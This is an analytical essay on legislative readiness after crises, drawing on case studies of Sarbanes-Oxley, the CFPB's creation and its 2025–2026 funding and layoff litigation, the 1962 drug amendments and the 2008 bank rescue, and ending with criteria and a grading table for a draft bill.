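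Another 25 studies examined consulting by auditors, mostly by comparing consulting fees with signs of poor auditing, such as later corrections to a company's accounts. Fifteen found no connection, one found none for the largest accounting firms, and three found that consulting improved audits. Five found harm, and one found it in only one version of its analysis. The best-known study to find harm was by Richard Frankel and colleagues, but its result disappeared when other researchers refined the method. Turner had sent that study to the Senate committee, and it was the only one any member of Congress mentioned in the hearings or debates.

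There was much less evidence on the other two provisions. One study of executive loans found that, on average, a loan to buy 100 shares increased a manager's holding by only eight. Romano still concluded that many loans served their purpose of giving managers a larger stake in the company, and called the blanket ban on them "self-evidently a public policy error". Two studies of how share prices responded to certification had conflicting results.

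Romano acknowledges that much of this research appeared after July 2002, but enough already existed on audit committees and consulting to justify caution. The studies are also limited as evidence against the Act because they cannot establish cause and effect, and they mostly compare large numbers of ordinary companies, so they may reveal little about rare frauds on Enron's scale.

Romano's account of the process is harder to dispute. The Senate committee held no hearing on the text of any bill and called no witnesses from business outside accounting and finance. Of the 53 senators who spoke about the main issues on the floor, 23 mentioned criminal penalties and 21 the oversight board, but only eight mentioned independent audit committees. Romano proposed making the four provisions optional and requiring Congress to review emergency laws later, for example through a sunset clause.

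### Replies and later evidence

The law professor John Coates replied in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007) that the Act's main purpose was to repair auditing, which by general agreement had been working badly. He considers the oversight board the Act's most important and promising part, and expects the law, though imperfect, to bring net benefits in the long run. The paper defends the Act as a whole more than it answers Romano, whose criticism did not cover the board.

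Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the drafting was uneven and that Congress did not examine the Act in the usual way. Brown attributes the force of the attacks partly to ideology, because the Act contradicted many scholars' belief that competition among states produces good corporate law. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also challenge what their subtitle calls the "received wisdom" about the Act. The economist Oliver Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, is closer to Romano on the Act's origins, attributing it to the public's need for action in a crisis rather than to sound principles.

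The early evidence on costs mostly concerned internal controls. In a January 2004 survey that Romano cites, companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help, software and extra audit fees. Those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200, a far larger share of their revenue. But only ten small companies answered, and some of the spending may have been a one-time cost of setting up the controls. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (John and Marano 2007), a Heritage Foundation report critical of the law, attributes most of the compliance costs to section 404. That section is only 168 words long, so the SEC and the new board had to decide much of what companies would have to do.

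Coates and Srinivasan found in *SOX After Ten Years* that the Act was still largely intact more than a decade after it passed, but that regulators and lawmakers had significantly changed how section 404 worked in practice. They also concluded that a full numerical comparison of the costs and benefits of financial regulation remained "aspirational, rather than feasible".

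## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: from a 2007 article to a federal agency

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress created it in Title X of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main regulatory law to follow the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, the proposal for a consumer finance agency consisted mainly of a magazine article and a forthcoming law review paper. No committee had considered any text for it, so the idea was much less advanced than the Senate's accounting bill had been in 2002.

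### A toaster and a mortgage

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard Law School professor who specialized in bankruptcy, published *Unsafe at Any Rate* in the journal *Democracy*. She opened by pointing out that nobody in America could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but a homeowner could refinance with a mortgage that had the same chance of ending in foreclosure, and the lender did not have to disclose the odds.

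Warren attributed the difference to regulation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, founded in 1972, could set safety standards for household goods, order recalls and ban dangerous products. For credit, Congress had relied on detailed disclosure laws, which specified even the size of the type but did not cover newer loan features. The typical credit card contract had grown from one page in the early 1980s to more than 30. States had lost most of their control over interest rates, because a federally chartered lender could follow a lenient state's rules while lending nationwide. Federal bank regulators cared mainly about whether banks were sound, and a lender that disliked its regulator could often switch to another. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision made 52 percent of subprime mortgages, the expensive loans sold mostly to people with weak credit.

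The article proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission that would set guidelines for disclosure, collect data on how people used financial products, review new products and require changes to dangerous ones before they went on sale. The commission could ban some contract terms and allow others only with a clearer explanation. Warren did not mind whether it was a separate agency or part of the existing product safety commission. The article did not specify how many commissioners there would be, who would fund the commission, what penalties it could impose or which powers the bank regulators would lose.

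A *New York Times* column described the article the day before it came out, and *Time* covered it the day it was published. Warren then kept repeating the idea, which is what Kingdon called softening up. In November 2008 she used the toaster example again in *Protect Financial Consumers*, an essay she wrote with her daughter, Tyagi, for a *Harper's* forum on how to save capitalism.

### What the law review article added

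Bar-Gill and Warren's *Making Credit Safer* (2008) made the fuller academic case in the same month. Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at New York University, studied how companies design contracts around customers' mistakes. Competition works only on the features that customers notice, so it does not always drive out bad products. A person who does not expect to carry a credit card balance will compare annual fees and ignore the interest rate, so a lender can advertise a low fee and earn its money from the interest.

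The article collected estimates of what such mistakes cost. PYMNTS's *What's Next with the Consumer Financial Protection Board* cites an estimate that people who pay high interest on a card while keeping savings that earn very little lose about $200 a year. Poorer people and racial minorities were the most likely to bear these costs. Some cardholders with savings may have had a good reason to keep cash, such as the risk of losing a job, so the figure probably includes some behavior that was not a mistake.

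Bar-Gill and Warren argued that a regulator needs both the authority to act and an incentive to use it. Bank regulators had authority over banks, but they put keeping banks sound ahead of protecting consumers. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) mission was to protect consumers, but it had no power over banks. The article therefore recommended a single federal regulator with broad powers to make and enforce rules, either as a new commission or as a division of an existing agency such as the Federal Reserve. It did not draft the statute needed to create one. Richard Epstein, a critic of the article, wrote for the Hoover Institution that few academic publications had influenced the law so directly.

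### From a commission to a bureau

In March 2009, Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois and Representative William Delahunt of Massachusetts, both Democrats, introduced bills to create the commission, keeping Warren's name for it. Neither bill became the basis of the law. In August, *Financial Product Safety Commission notes and sources* (2009) listed both bills, S. 566 and H.R. 1705, as referred to committee, and also listed a separate proposal from the Obama administration.

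The Treasury Department published the administration's version in a white paper on financial reform on June 17, 2009. The paper renamed the commission the Consumer Financial Protection Agency and kept it independent, run by a board. The agency would take over the bank regulators' consumer protection work. It could also require lenders to offer "plain vanilla" products, such as a simple fixed-rate mortgage, alongside more complicated ones. This was not in Warren's 2007 article, but Michael Barr, the Treasury official who led work on the agency, had proposed something similar in 2008 with two behavioral scientists.

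Treasury sent Congress a draft bill at the end of June. Barney Frank, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, introduced it as H.R. 3126 on July 8. It was the first bill for the agency with the backing of both the administration and a committee chair, and it came almost ten months after Lehman failed.

The first major loss was the plain vanilla requirement, which Frank dropped in September after banks objected that the government would be designing their products. The agency could still forbid unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, but it could not make a lender offer a particular loan.

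Car dealers won an exemption in Frank's committee the next month, through an amendment by John Campbell, a California Republican. Dealers often arrange a customer's loan, add to the interest rate and sell the loan to a bank or finance company. Warren had criticized mortgage brokers for a similar practice, and the 2007 article had listed car loans among the products to review. The Defense Department wanted the agency to cover dealers because some took advantage of service members. But almost every congressional district has car dealers, and many Democrats voted for the exemption.

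The House folded the agency into H.R. 4173, a much larger bill on financial regulation, and passed it 223–202 on December 11 with no Republican votes. An amendment to replace the agency with a council of existing regulators failed by only 15 votes. The House bill kept the agency independent, led at first by one director and later by a five-member commission.

In the Senate, Christopher Dodd, who now chaired the Banking Committee, also began by proposing an independent agency in a discussion draft of November 2009. Two months later the Democrats lost a special election in Massachusetts, and with it the 60th vote they needed to end debate. Dodd negotiated with Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, about putting the agency inside the Federal Reserve. The talks ended without a deal, but Dodd's bill of March 2010 still put the agency there.

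The new bureau was inside the Federal Reserve mostly in name. The president would appoint a single director for five years and could remove the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Federal Reserve had to fund the bureau up to a fixed limit but could not interfere with its rules or cases. As a check on this independence, Congress let a new Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of financial agencies, set aside a bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if it endangered the banking system or financial stability. The threshold is high, and the council overturned no rule in the bureau's first decade.

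The Senate passed its bill 59–39 on May 20, 2010, with car dealers still covered. Four days later it voted 60–30 to urge its negotiators to accept an exemption for dealers, and the final law exempts most of them, though not those that lend their own money. The law also leaves out most insurance, which Warren had wanted to include. States kept the right to set stricter rules. The Senate approved the final text 60–39 on July 15, with three Republicans in favor, and President Obama signed it on July 21.

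### Allies and opponents

Warren was better placed to promote the idea after Lehman failed. The law that authorized the 2008 bank rescue also created a Congressional Oversight Panel to watch how the Treasury spent the money. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, appointed Warren to the panel, which chose her as its chair. The post gave her no power over legislation, but it brought regular press coverage and gave committees a reason to listen to her.

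A week after the white paper, the panel's chair told Frank's committee that a broken credit market had caused the financial crisis, in testimony titled *Regulatory Restructuring* (Warren 2009). The 2007 article had been mostly about harm to families. Supporters of the money laundering bills had changed their emphasis in a similar way after September 11. Losses on bad mortgages helped bring down financial firms, but the connection was weaker for payday loans and credit cards, which the agency would also regulate.

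Consumer groups, labor unions and civil rights organizations campaigned together as Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of more than 200 groups formed in 2009. The National Consumers League, a long-established consumer group, explained the original plan in *Elizabeth Warren's Financial Services Product Safety Commission Proposal*, again using the toaster example. Inside government, Barr and Frank did much of the work of drafting the legislation and finding votes for it.

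The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association led the opposition. The Chamber ran advertisements suggesting that the agency would regulate even butchers who let customers pay later. Some bank regulators, including officials at the Federal Reserve, also resisted losing their powers. Congress reduced opposition from small banks by leaving those with assets of $10 billion or less under their existing examiners, although they still had to follow the agency's rules.

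The concessions worried some of the agency's supporters. In March 2010, while Dodd was still looking for Republican votes, Warren said publicly that she would rather have no agency than a weak one.

### Why it took 22 months

Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after Lehman failed, while Sarbanes-Oxley became law five weeks after WorldCom's disclosure and nearly eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Senators had done committee work between the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but in 2008 nobody had done similar work on a consumer agency.

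A credit card bill from the same period is a closer comparison. In March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, Warren testified to a House subcommittee on H.R. 5244, which would have restricted some of the card companies' practices. In her testimony, *Credit Card Practices that Undermine Consumer Safety* (Warren 2008), she called the changes modest. The House passed the bill that September, but the Senate did not act. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2009, and Obama signed a version on May 22, almost a month before the Treasury published its plan for the agency. Besides its finished text, the card bill had the advantage that the Federal Reserve had already adopted similar rules, which left the companies less to defend.

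Creating an agency raised many more questions than changing the rules for one product. The drafters had to decide which powers seven existing agencies would give up and what would happen to the staff who used them. They also had to decide which companies the new agency would cover, how it would punish violations, where its money would come from and how far states could go beyond its rules. Warren's articles had answered few of these questions in enough detail for a statute. Each question gave an industry or a regulator something to bargain over, as the car dealers did.

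Better preparation would have removed only part of the delay. Congress spent the most urgent weeks of the crisis on the bank rescue, a new president took office in January 2009, and the Senate spent much of that year on health care. The agency was also created by one title of a bill that covered derivatives, failing banks and much else, so it had to wait for agreement on all of them. The size of that bill may have helped the agency, since a separate bill to create it might never have won 60 votes in the Senate.

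### How durable the design has proved

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the bureau started with almost no Republican support. It took over its powers in July 2011, after a year of preparation, part of which Warren led. By then, Senate Republicans had refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013.

The limit on firing the bureau's director and funding that did not depend on an annual vote in Congress were supposed to protect the bureau from hostile politicians. Challenges to both reached the Supreme Court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court ruled 5–4 that the limit on firing was unconstitutional because the bureau had a single head with substantial executive power. The bureau survived, but a new president could now replace the director at once. The ruling did not extend to traditional commissions with several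 members, so the commission Warren first proposed would have been safer from this challenge.

The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), holding 7–2 that Congress may fund an agency through a standing law that identifies the source and purpose of the money. But the bureau's law lets the director decide how much the bureau needs, up to the limit, and Congress had not planned for a director who wanted almost no money.

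President Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and soon put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. Under Vought the bureau dropped cases, withdrew guidance and rescinded rules, as Bieker, Kim and Groh (2025) describe in *Regulatory Rollback And Lingering Limbo*. By June 2026 the bureau had been largely inoperable since Trump returned to office, according to AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026). Congress made one lasting change, in July 2025, when it cut the bureau's maximum funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. It did so in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

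The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. By law, its funds come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Justice Department concluded in a November 2025 opinion that there were currently none. National Law Review's *CFPB Says its Funding Structure is Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the bureau had previously counted revenues as earnings but now counted only profits. The Federal Reserve had been unprofitable since 2022. The bureau's enforcement chief resigned over this interpretation and the plan to hand the bureau's court cases to the Justice Department, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB's enforcement chief resigns, citing 'no path' forward*.

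A federal judge rejected the argument on December 30, 2025. Ten days later, Vought requested $145 million, enough to keep the bureau open through March, according to the Economic Policy Institute. In September 2026, another judge ruled that the attempt to halt funding was unlawful and unconstitutional. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports two similar decisions by other judges.

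Courts have also held up the layoffs. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, but a district judge blocked it in March 2025. A revised plan a year later would have cut about two-thirds of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) puts the cut at around half of the remaining staff. On June 19, 2026, the appeals court refused to let the cuts go ahead immediately and sent the plan back to the district judge. It did not decide how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026).

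These rulings have kept the bureau in existence but have not restored its work. Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein (2026) observe in *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* that leaders who want the bureau to do only the legal minimum can achieve that with or without a large budget and staff.

The next decisions depend partly on Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau, whom Trump nominated as director in June 2026. In July both sides in the layoffs case agreed to wait for the Senate. The judge paused the dispute over the new plan until 60 days after Johnson's confirmation or January 3, 2027, whichever comes first (Orrick, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation*, 2026). Mark Paoletta replaced Vought as acting director on August 1. The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson's nomination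 13–11 on September 17 in a party-line vote (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). Warren, now a senator and the committee's senior Democrat, opposes Johnson and says the bureau has returned more than $21 billion to consumers (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Trump Nomination of Brian Johnson to be CFPB Director*, 2026).

Vought had supported abolishing the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026) reports that Johnson declined to endorse that at the confirmation hearing and called the bureau "a creature of statute". Johnson wants Congress to change the law but did not say how.

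## Two contrasting cases: the 1962 drug law and the 2008 bank rescue

In the cases so far, the more complete the existing text was, the sooner Congress could turn it into law after a shock. Two other laws fit this pattern less well. In 1962, after a medical disaster, Congress passed a senator's drug bill that had been in preparation for years, but without the measures on prices that had been its main purpose. In 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue 13 days after receiving a three-page proposal that no committee had worked on.

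### Kefauver's campaign against drug prices

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. In 1959, after investigating the steel and car industries, he announced that drug companies would be next (AIHP, *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*). The hearings lasted 17 months and produced more than 10,000 pages of testimony (Wilkening 2019, *The price of pills*). One company charged 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost a cent to make. Because doctors chose the drugs but patients paid for them, manufacturers had little reason to compete on price. Kefauver blamed high prices mainly on American patent law, which protected the drug itself, while many other countries protected only the process for making it.

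Kefauver's 1961 bill, S. 1552, would have given a drug company three years of exclusive sales instead of the usual 17-year patent monopoly. The company would then have had to license the drug to any qualified competitor for an 8 percent royalty. A modified version of an existing drug could get its own patent only if it worked significantly better. The bill also required manufacturers to hold a federal license and to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective. The 1938 law then in force required them to show only that a drug was safe, and let them start selling it if the agency did not act within 60 days, according to the FDA's history of the amendments.

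Like Kefauver, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was drafting drug legislation. Theodore Ellenbogen, one of its lawyers, wrote most of its food and drug bills. In an interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he said the department had been planning many of the same safety and effectiveness rules, and that Kefauver had picked them up from officials' testimony. The interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, thought Kefauver's hearings had pushed the department into action. Letters from 1960 partly support McFadyen. The department sent Congress a draft on July 1, 1960, about two weeks after Kefauver introduced his first drug bill, and Ellenbogen wrote at the time that it had gone up on a "crash" basis. He had forgotten the episode by 1974. Whoever had the ideas first, by early 1962 there were two sets of text on drug safety and effectiveness,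 and only Kefauver's also dealt with patents.

Ellenbogen thought the section on modified drugs would not work as written. A patent covers a chemical compound whatever its use, so a company could have avoided the test of medical value by describing another use for the compound. He explained this in a staff memorandum, but Kefauver's staff kept their approach.

### How the price provisions disappeared

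The drug industry's trade association told senators that the bill threatened the industry's existence, and companies advertised in popular magazines to defend the patent system. They also presented the dispute as free enterprise against communism. The American Medical Association, which relied heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practicing doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Even the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which supported most of the bill, questioned why drug companies should have different patent rules from everyone else.

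Wilkening writes that Kefauver refused to remove any provision and so lost the Kennedy administration's support. Wilbur Cohen, who handled legislation for the health department, later told McFadyen that he had favored compulsory licensing in principle but did not think it had enough votes.

In the spring of 1962 a Senate subcommittee removed compulsory licensing from the bill. On April 10 President Kennedy then wrote to James Eastland, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, urging the committee to move ahead with the other provisions. In June Eastland arranged for the department's negotiators to settle the text with the industry's lawyers, and did not invite Kefauver. Ellenbogen, who took part, had asked for Kefauver to be represented and thought excluding him was a mistake. The companies were ready to accept a limited law because the hearings had damaged their reputation and they wanted the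 matter closed. As Ellenbogen remembered it, they proposed, among other things, that a manufacturer should need only "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked. Kefauver learned of the negotiations at a committee meeting and denounced them on the Senate floor.

### What thalidomide changed

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries before its ban in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate. But *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients had taken it in an unregulated trial.

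The story reached the American public in July 1962, about eight months after the ban. The committee reopened negotiations on the bill, this time with Kefauver's staff taking part, and Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10. The law requires substantial evidence that a new drug is effective for its stated use, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. That evidence must come from "adequate and well controlled investigations", a requirement that helped make the randomized trial standard in medicine. The FDA also took over regulating prescription drug advertising and began to review drugs it had already approved. By 1984 it had found more than 1,000 products ineffective.

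Kefauver got some smaller measures that could help cheaper competitors, such as a rule that labels print a drug's generic name at least half as large as its brand name. He did not get compulsory licensing or the limits on patents for modified drugs. *Orphans in the Market* likewise finds that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The new testing requirements also made drugs slower to develop, and in 1984 Congress extended patents to make up for time lost during approval. The law named after Kefauver therefore led indirectly to longer patents, the opposite of what he had wanted.

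The thalidomide disaster neither defeated nor revived the price provisions. They were in serious trouble well before the story broke, and a scandal about birth defects gave senators no new reason to change patent law. The disaster's connection to the effectiveness rule was also fairly loose, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old safety law. The trial in which 20,000 people took the drug exposed a clearer gap in the law, which the amendments addressed by giving the FDA authority over how companies test drugs on people.

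Historians disagree about how hasty the 1962 amendments were. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which blames them for entrenching animal testing, calls them "knee-jerk legislation". That description is hard to apply to the effectiveness rule, because two groups of drafters had been working on it for about two years. The 1938 law came about in a similar way. The bill had been before three Congresses, and it gained its section on new drugs only after a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937.

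Congress might have passed a weaker law even without thalidomide. Ellenbogen recalled that by June the administration, the industry and leading senators of both parties all wanted some kind of bill. But McFadyen's introduction to the National Library of Medicine interview says there would probably have been no law at all, and MDedge says that any legislation had seemed doomed.

### A plan to break the glass

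In 2008 the material prepared in advance was an internal Treasury Department memo. Henry Paulson, who became Treasury secretary in July 2006, told his staff early on to prepare for a financial crisis. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two of his aides, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a plan for a much larger emergency. They called it "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms meant only for emergencies. Paulson and the two aides took it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

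*The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009) describes the memo's four options. The government could buy banks' bad mortgage investments, insure those investments, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans that it guaranteed. The memo went through more than a dozen versions and outlined a $500 billion fund.

All four options needed new legislation, but the Treasury did not ask for any that spring. The economy was still growing, and officials could not imagine Congress giving them so much money. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked on the rescue at the Treasury, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that a failed request might have set off the collapse the Treasury was trying to prevent. Swagel thought Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could honestly say that the financial system was close to collapse, and that by then it might be too late. The plan had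 circulated only within the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, so it had none of the softening up that Kingdon described.

### Thirteen days in Congress

The government rescued the insurer AIG on September 16, the day after Lehman Brothers failed. On September 18, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for the power to buy troubled mortgage assets. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page text on September 20. It would have let the secretary spend $700 billion over two years on terms the secretary chose, and it would have barred courts from reviewing those decisions. Swagel says the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, but concedes that sending something so short was a communication mistake.

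Congress wrote most of the safeguards during the following week. Negotiators added limits on executives' pay, a special inspector general and the oversight panel that Elizabeth Warren later chaired. They made only half of the money available at first. They also required firms that sold assets to the Treasury to give it warrants, rights to buy their shares at a set price, so that taxpayers would gain if the firms recovered.

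Leaders of both parties agreed on the text on September 27, but the House rejected it 205–228 two days later. The S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent that day, wiping out more than $1 trillion in market value. On October 1 the Senate passed a longer version by attaching it to an unrelated House bill on mental health insurance. The new text temporarily raised the limit on federally insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 and included a large package of tax breaks. The House approved it 263–171 on October 3, and President Bush signed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act the same day.

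The haste left problems in the text. Swagel complains that the warrants made it hard to compare bids, because a bank would be selling the Treasury a claim on its own shares along with the mortgage assets. Another clause generally stopped the Treasury from paying more for an asset than the seller had paid. This discouraged investors from buying assets from banks and reselling them to the government, although the aim was to get those assets off the banks' books. More time might not have fixed this clause, since Swagel says Congress ignored the Treasury's objection to it.

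### From buying assets to buying shares

Ten days after the bill passed, the Treasury told the heads of the nine largest banks that it wanted to invest directly in their companies. It set aside $250 billion of the first $350 billion to buy preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and in this case gave the government almost no say in running the banks. On November 12, Paulson announced that the Treasury would not buy the mortgage assets. By late January 2009, the Treasury had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions.

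Officials had practical reasons for switching from buying assets to investing in banks. To buy the assets, they would have had to price more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and they could not have made the first small test purchases before December. Money also went further as bank capital. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar invested in a bank could support $8 to $12 of lending, but would buy only a dollar's worth of assets.

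One broad definition in the Act allowed the switch. Besides mortgage assets, the Treasury could buy "any other financial instrument" if the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve chairman, decided that financial stability required it. A Brookings essay (2008) pointed out soon afterward that Congress had authorized direct investment in banks, whatever members had intended.

Whether the Treasury misled Congress is debatable. Swagel insists that Paulson meant to buy assets and changed course only because markets kept getting worse. But he also says that a proposal to buy shares in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. Jester and colleagues report that Paulson had already told Bush, before the final vote, that investing in banks would probably be necessary. These accounts could both be true if Paulson still hoped to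 buy assets as well, but they suggest that members voted with less information than the administration had. All of these authors helped run the rescue, and Swagel admits that his account will look self-serving.

The change also undid part of what members had bargained for. The Act directed the Treasury to help homeowners by modifying the mortgages it acquired, but this had little effect once the Treasury decided not to buy mortgages. By November officials doubted that Congress would release the second $350 billion, and concluded they would have to promise to spend $50 billion of it on preventing foreclosures.

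Congress could act in 13 days largely because it gave money to an existing department and left the choice of method until later. It could not have postponed as much in a law that had to set up a new regulator, such as Dodd-Frank. Members also saw markets fall within hours of a no vote, and few other kinds of crisis would show the effects so quickly. The April memo still helped, because buying shares in banks was already on the Treasury's list when asset purchases proved too slow. But the memo had not settled the terms, and staff had to work out most of them in four days in October.

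## What makes a draft ready for rapid enactment

Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue faster than the other four laws, although the bill started as only three pages. The consumer bureau took longest, even though Warren had proposed it more than a year before Lehman failed. Proposing an idea early therefore does not guarantee quick passage, and Congress can sometimes act quickly without a finished text.

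The five cases suggest four criteria for judging a draft. Text readiness means the statutory language is complete. Coalition readiness means sponsors, committee leaders, both chambers and the president could agree on the draft quickly. Implementation readiness means an agency could make the law work once it passes. Fit means supporters can present the draft as an answer to the event.

### Text readiness

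A ready draft is complete statutory language that attorneys in the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel have reviewed. It specifies whom the law covers, what they must do, the enforcing agency's powers and the penalties. Warren's articles didn't specify most of this, and members of Congress later bargained over each missing provision.

Definitions need separate attention because new technology can make them outdated, as happened with the pen-register statute. Drafters can reduce this risk by describing a function instead of a device, or by letting an agency update the definition.

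But leaving a definition to an agency may only postpone the argument. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks to the government. The law was well prepared. According to gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, it drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. But Congress left an agency to decide exactly which incidents companies must report. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there was still no settled definition.

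The last part of a ready draft is a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. An estimate is easier to add late than a definition, since the office finished its estimate for the Senate's accounting bill nine days after the committee vote.

### Coalition readiness

Having the committee chair as sponsor helps a bill, because the chair controls the committee's agenda. In the 1960s Abraham Ribicoff, a junior senator from Connecticut, introduced a car safety bill with 12 cosponsors, but it stalled in the Commerce Committee. Early the next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, put much of its language into his own bill, which became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*).

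A companion bill in the other chamber matters because a bill that passes one chamber often dies in the other. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed more than 700 House-passed bills in each of the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023. In each Congress, between 56 and 61 percent died without any Senate action, and only 28 percent became law as standalone bills. The study did not test whether companions improve the odds, but a companion at least gives the second chamber a sponsor and a text that its members already know.

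The draft also needs support from members of both parties, since most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Committee jurisdiction should be clear, and the sponsors should already have bargained over the main dispute. Leahy's pen-register bills left one dispute about judicial review open, and the administration won it after the attacks. A president willing to sign can save weeks of negotiation.

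Finally, the bill needs floor time or another bill that can carry its text. About 300 of the 10,000 bills introduced in a typical Congress become law under their own numbers. Counting bills whose text passes inside another bill roughly doubles that number, according to LegBranch. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. The practice seems to be growing. Volden and Wiseman counted 36 Senate bills that got past the committee stage and became law this way in 2017–18, and 102 in 2021–22. A draft that can be split into short, self-contained sections is probably easier to attach to the defense authorization bill than one whose parts all depend on each other.

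### Implementation readiness

A law takes effect sooner if it gives the work to an agency that already has staff and money. The Treasury could start investing in banks within weeks of the 2008 bailout vote, whereas the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed a year to prepare before it took over its powers.

An agency needs working methods as well as money and staff. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's June 2026 legislative blueprint, which would require the government to evaluate advanced models before release. Methods for measuring some of the risks do not exist yet, so Congress could displace state laws immediately and then wait years for a working federal replacement. The blueprint would also let a company release its model if the agency missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little control. Khan thinks public reporting by companies is the part that could start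 soonest, because usable templates exist.

Two further tests are whether some duties take effect early, without waiting for a long rulemaking, and whether the agency has any emergency powers it may need for a danger that is still unfolding. In 2008, a broad clause worked as such a power by letting the Treasury switch to buying bank shares.

### Fit

Supporters need a believable connection between a remedy and the disaster, even if the remedy does not address the exact cause. The money laundering controls had such a connection in 2001, but Kefauver's patent limits did not in 1962.

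How quickly a draft is enacted also depends on the kind of event. Birkland contrasted the public outrage over the Exxon Valdez spill, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock, with the intangible effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A draft that covers several kinds of harm is therefore more likely to fit the event that occurs, although its breadth may attract more opponents.

Good fit makes passage easier without making the remedy right, which was Romano's complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley.

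### Grading S. 2673 before WorldCom's disclosure

As an example, the table shows how the Senate accounting bill did on the tests as of June 24, 2002, the day before WorldCom disclosed its misstatements.

| Test | Position on June 24, 2002 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | |
| Complete language | Committee had amended and approved a full text | Met |
| Durable definitions | Public companies and their auditors were familiar legal categories; the new board could add to the list of banned services | Met |
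| Powers and penalties | Board could set standards, inspect firms and punish them; few criminal penalties yet | Mostly met |
| Cost estimate | Not yet issued | Not met |
| **Coalition** | | |
| Sponsor who controls a committee | Sarbanes chaired the Banking Committee | Met |
| Companion bill | House had passed a much milder bill | Not met |
| Both parties | Six of ten committee Republicans in favor | Met |
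| Settled jurisdiction | Clear for auditing; criminal penalties belonged to the Judiciary Committee | Mostly met |
| Main dispute bargained | Sarbanes had a deal with Enzi, but not with Gramm or the House | Partly met |
| President willing to sign | No commitment | Uncertain |
| Vehicle or floor time | Daschle could only offer to try after the August recess | Not met |
| **Implementation** | | |
| Agency with staff and money | SEC existed; the board did not, but the bill provided for its fees and members | Partly met |
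| Working methods | Professional auditing standards existed | Met |
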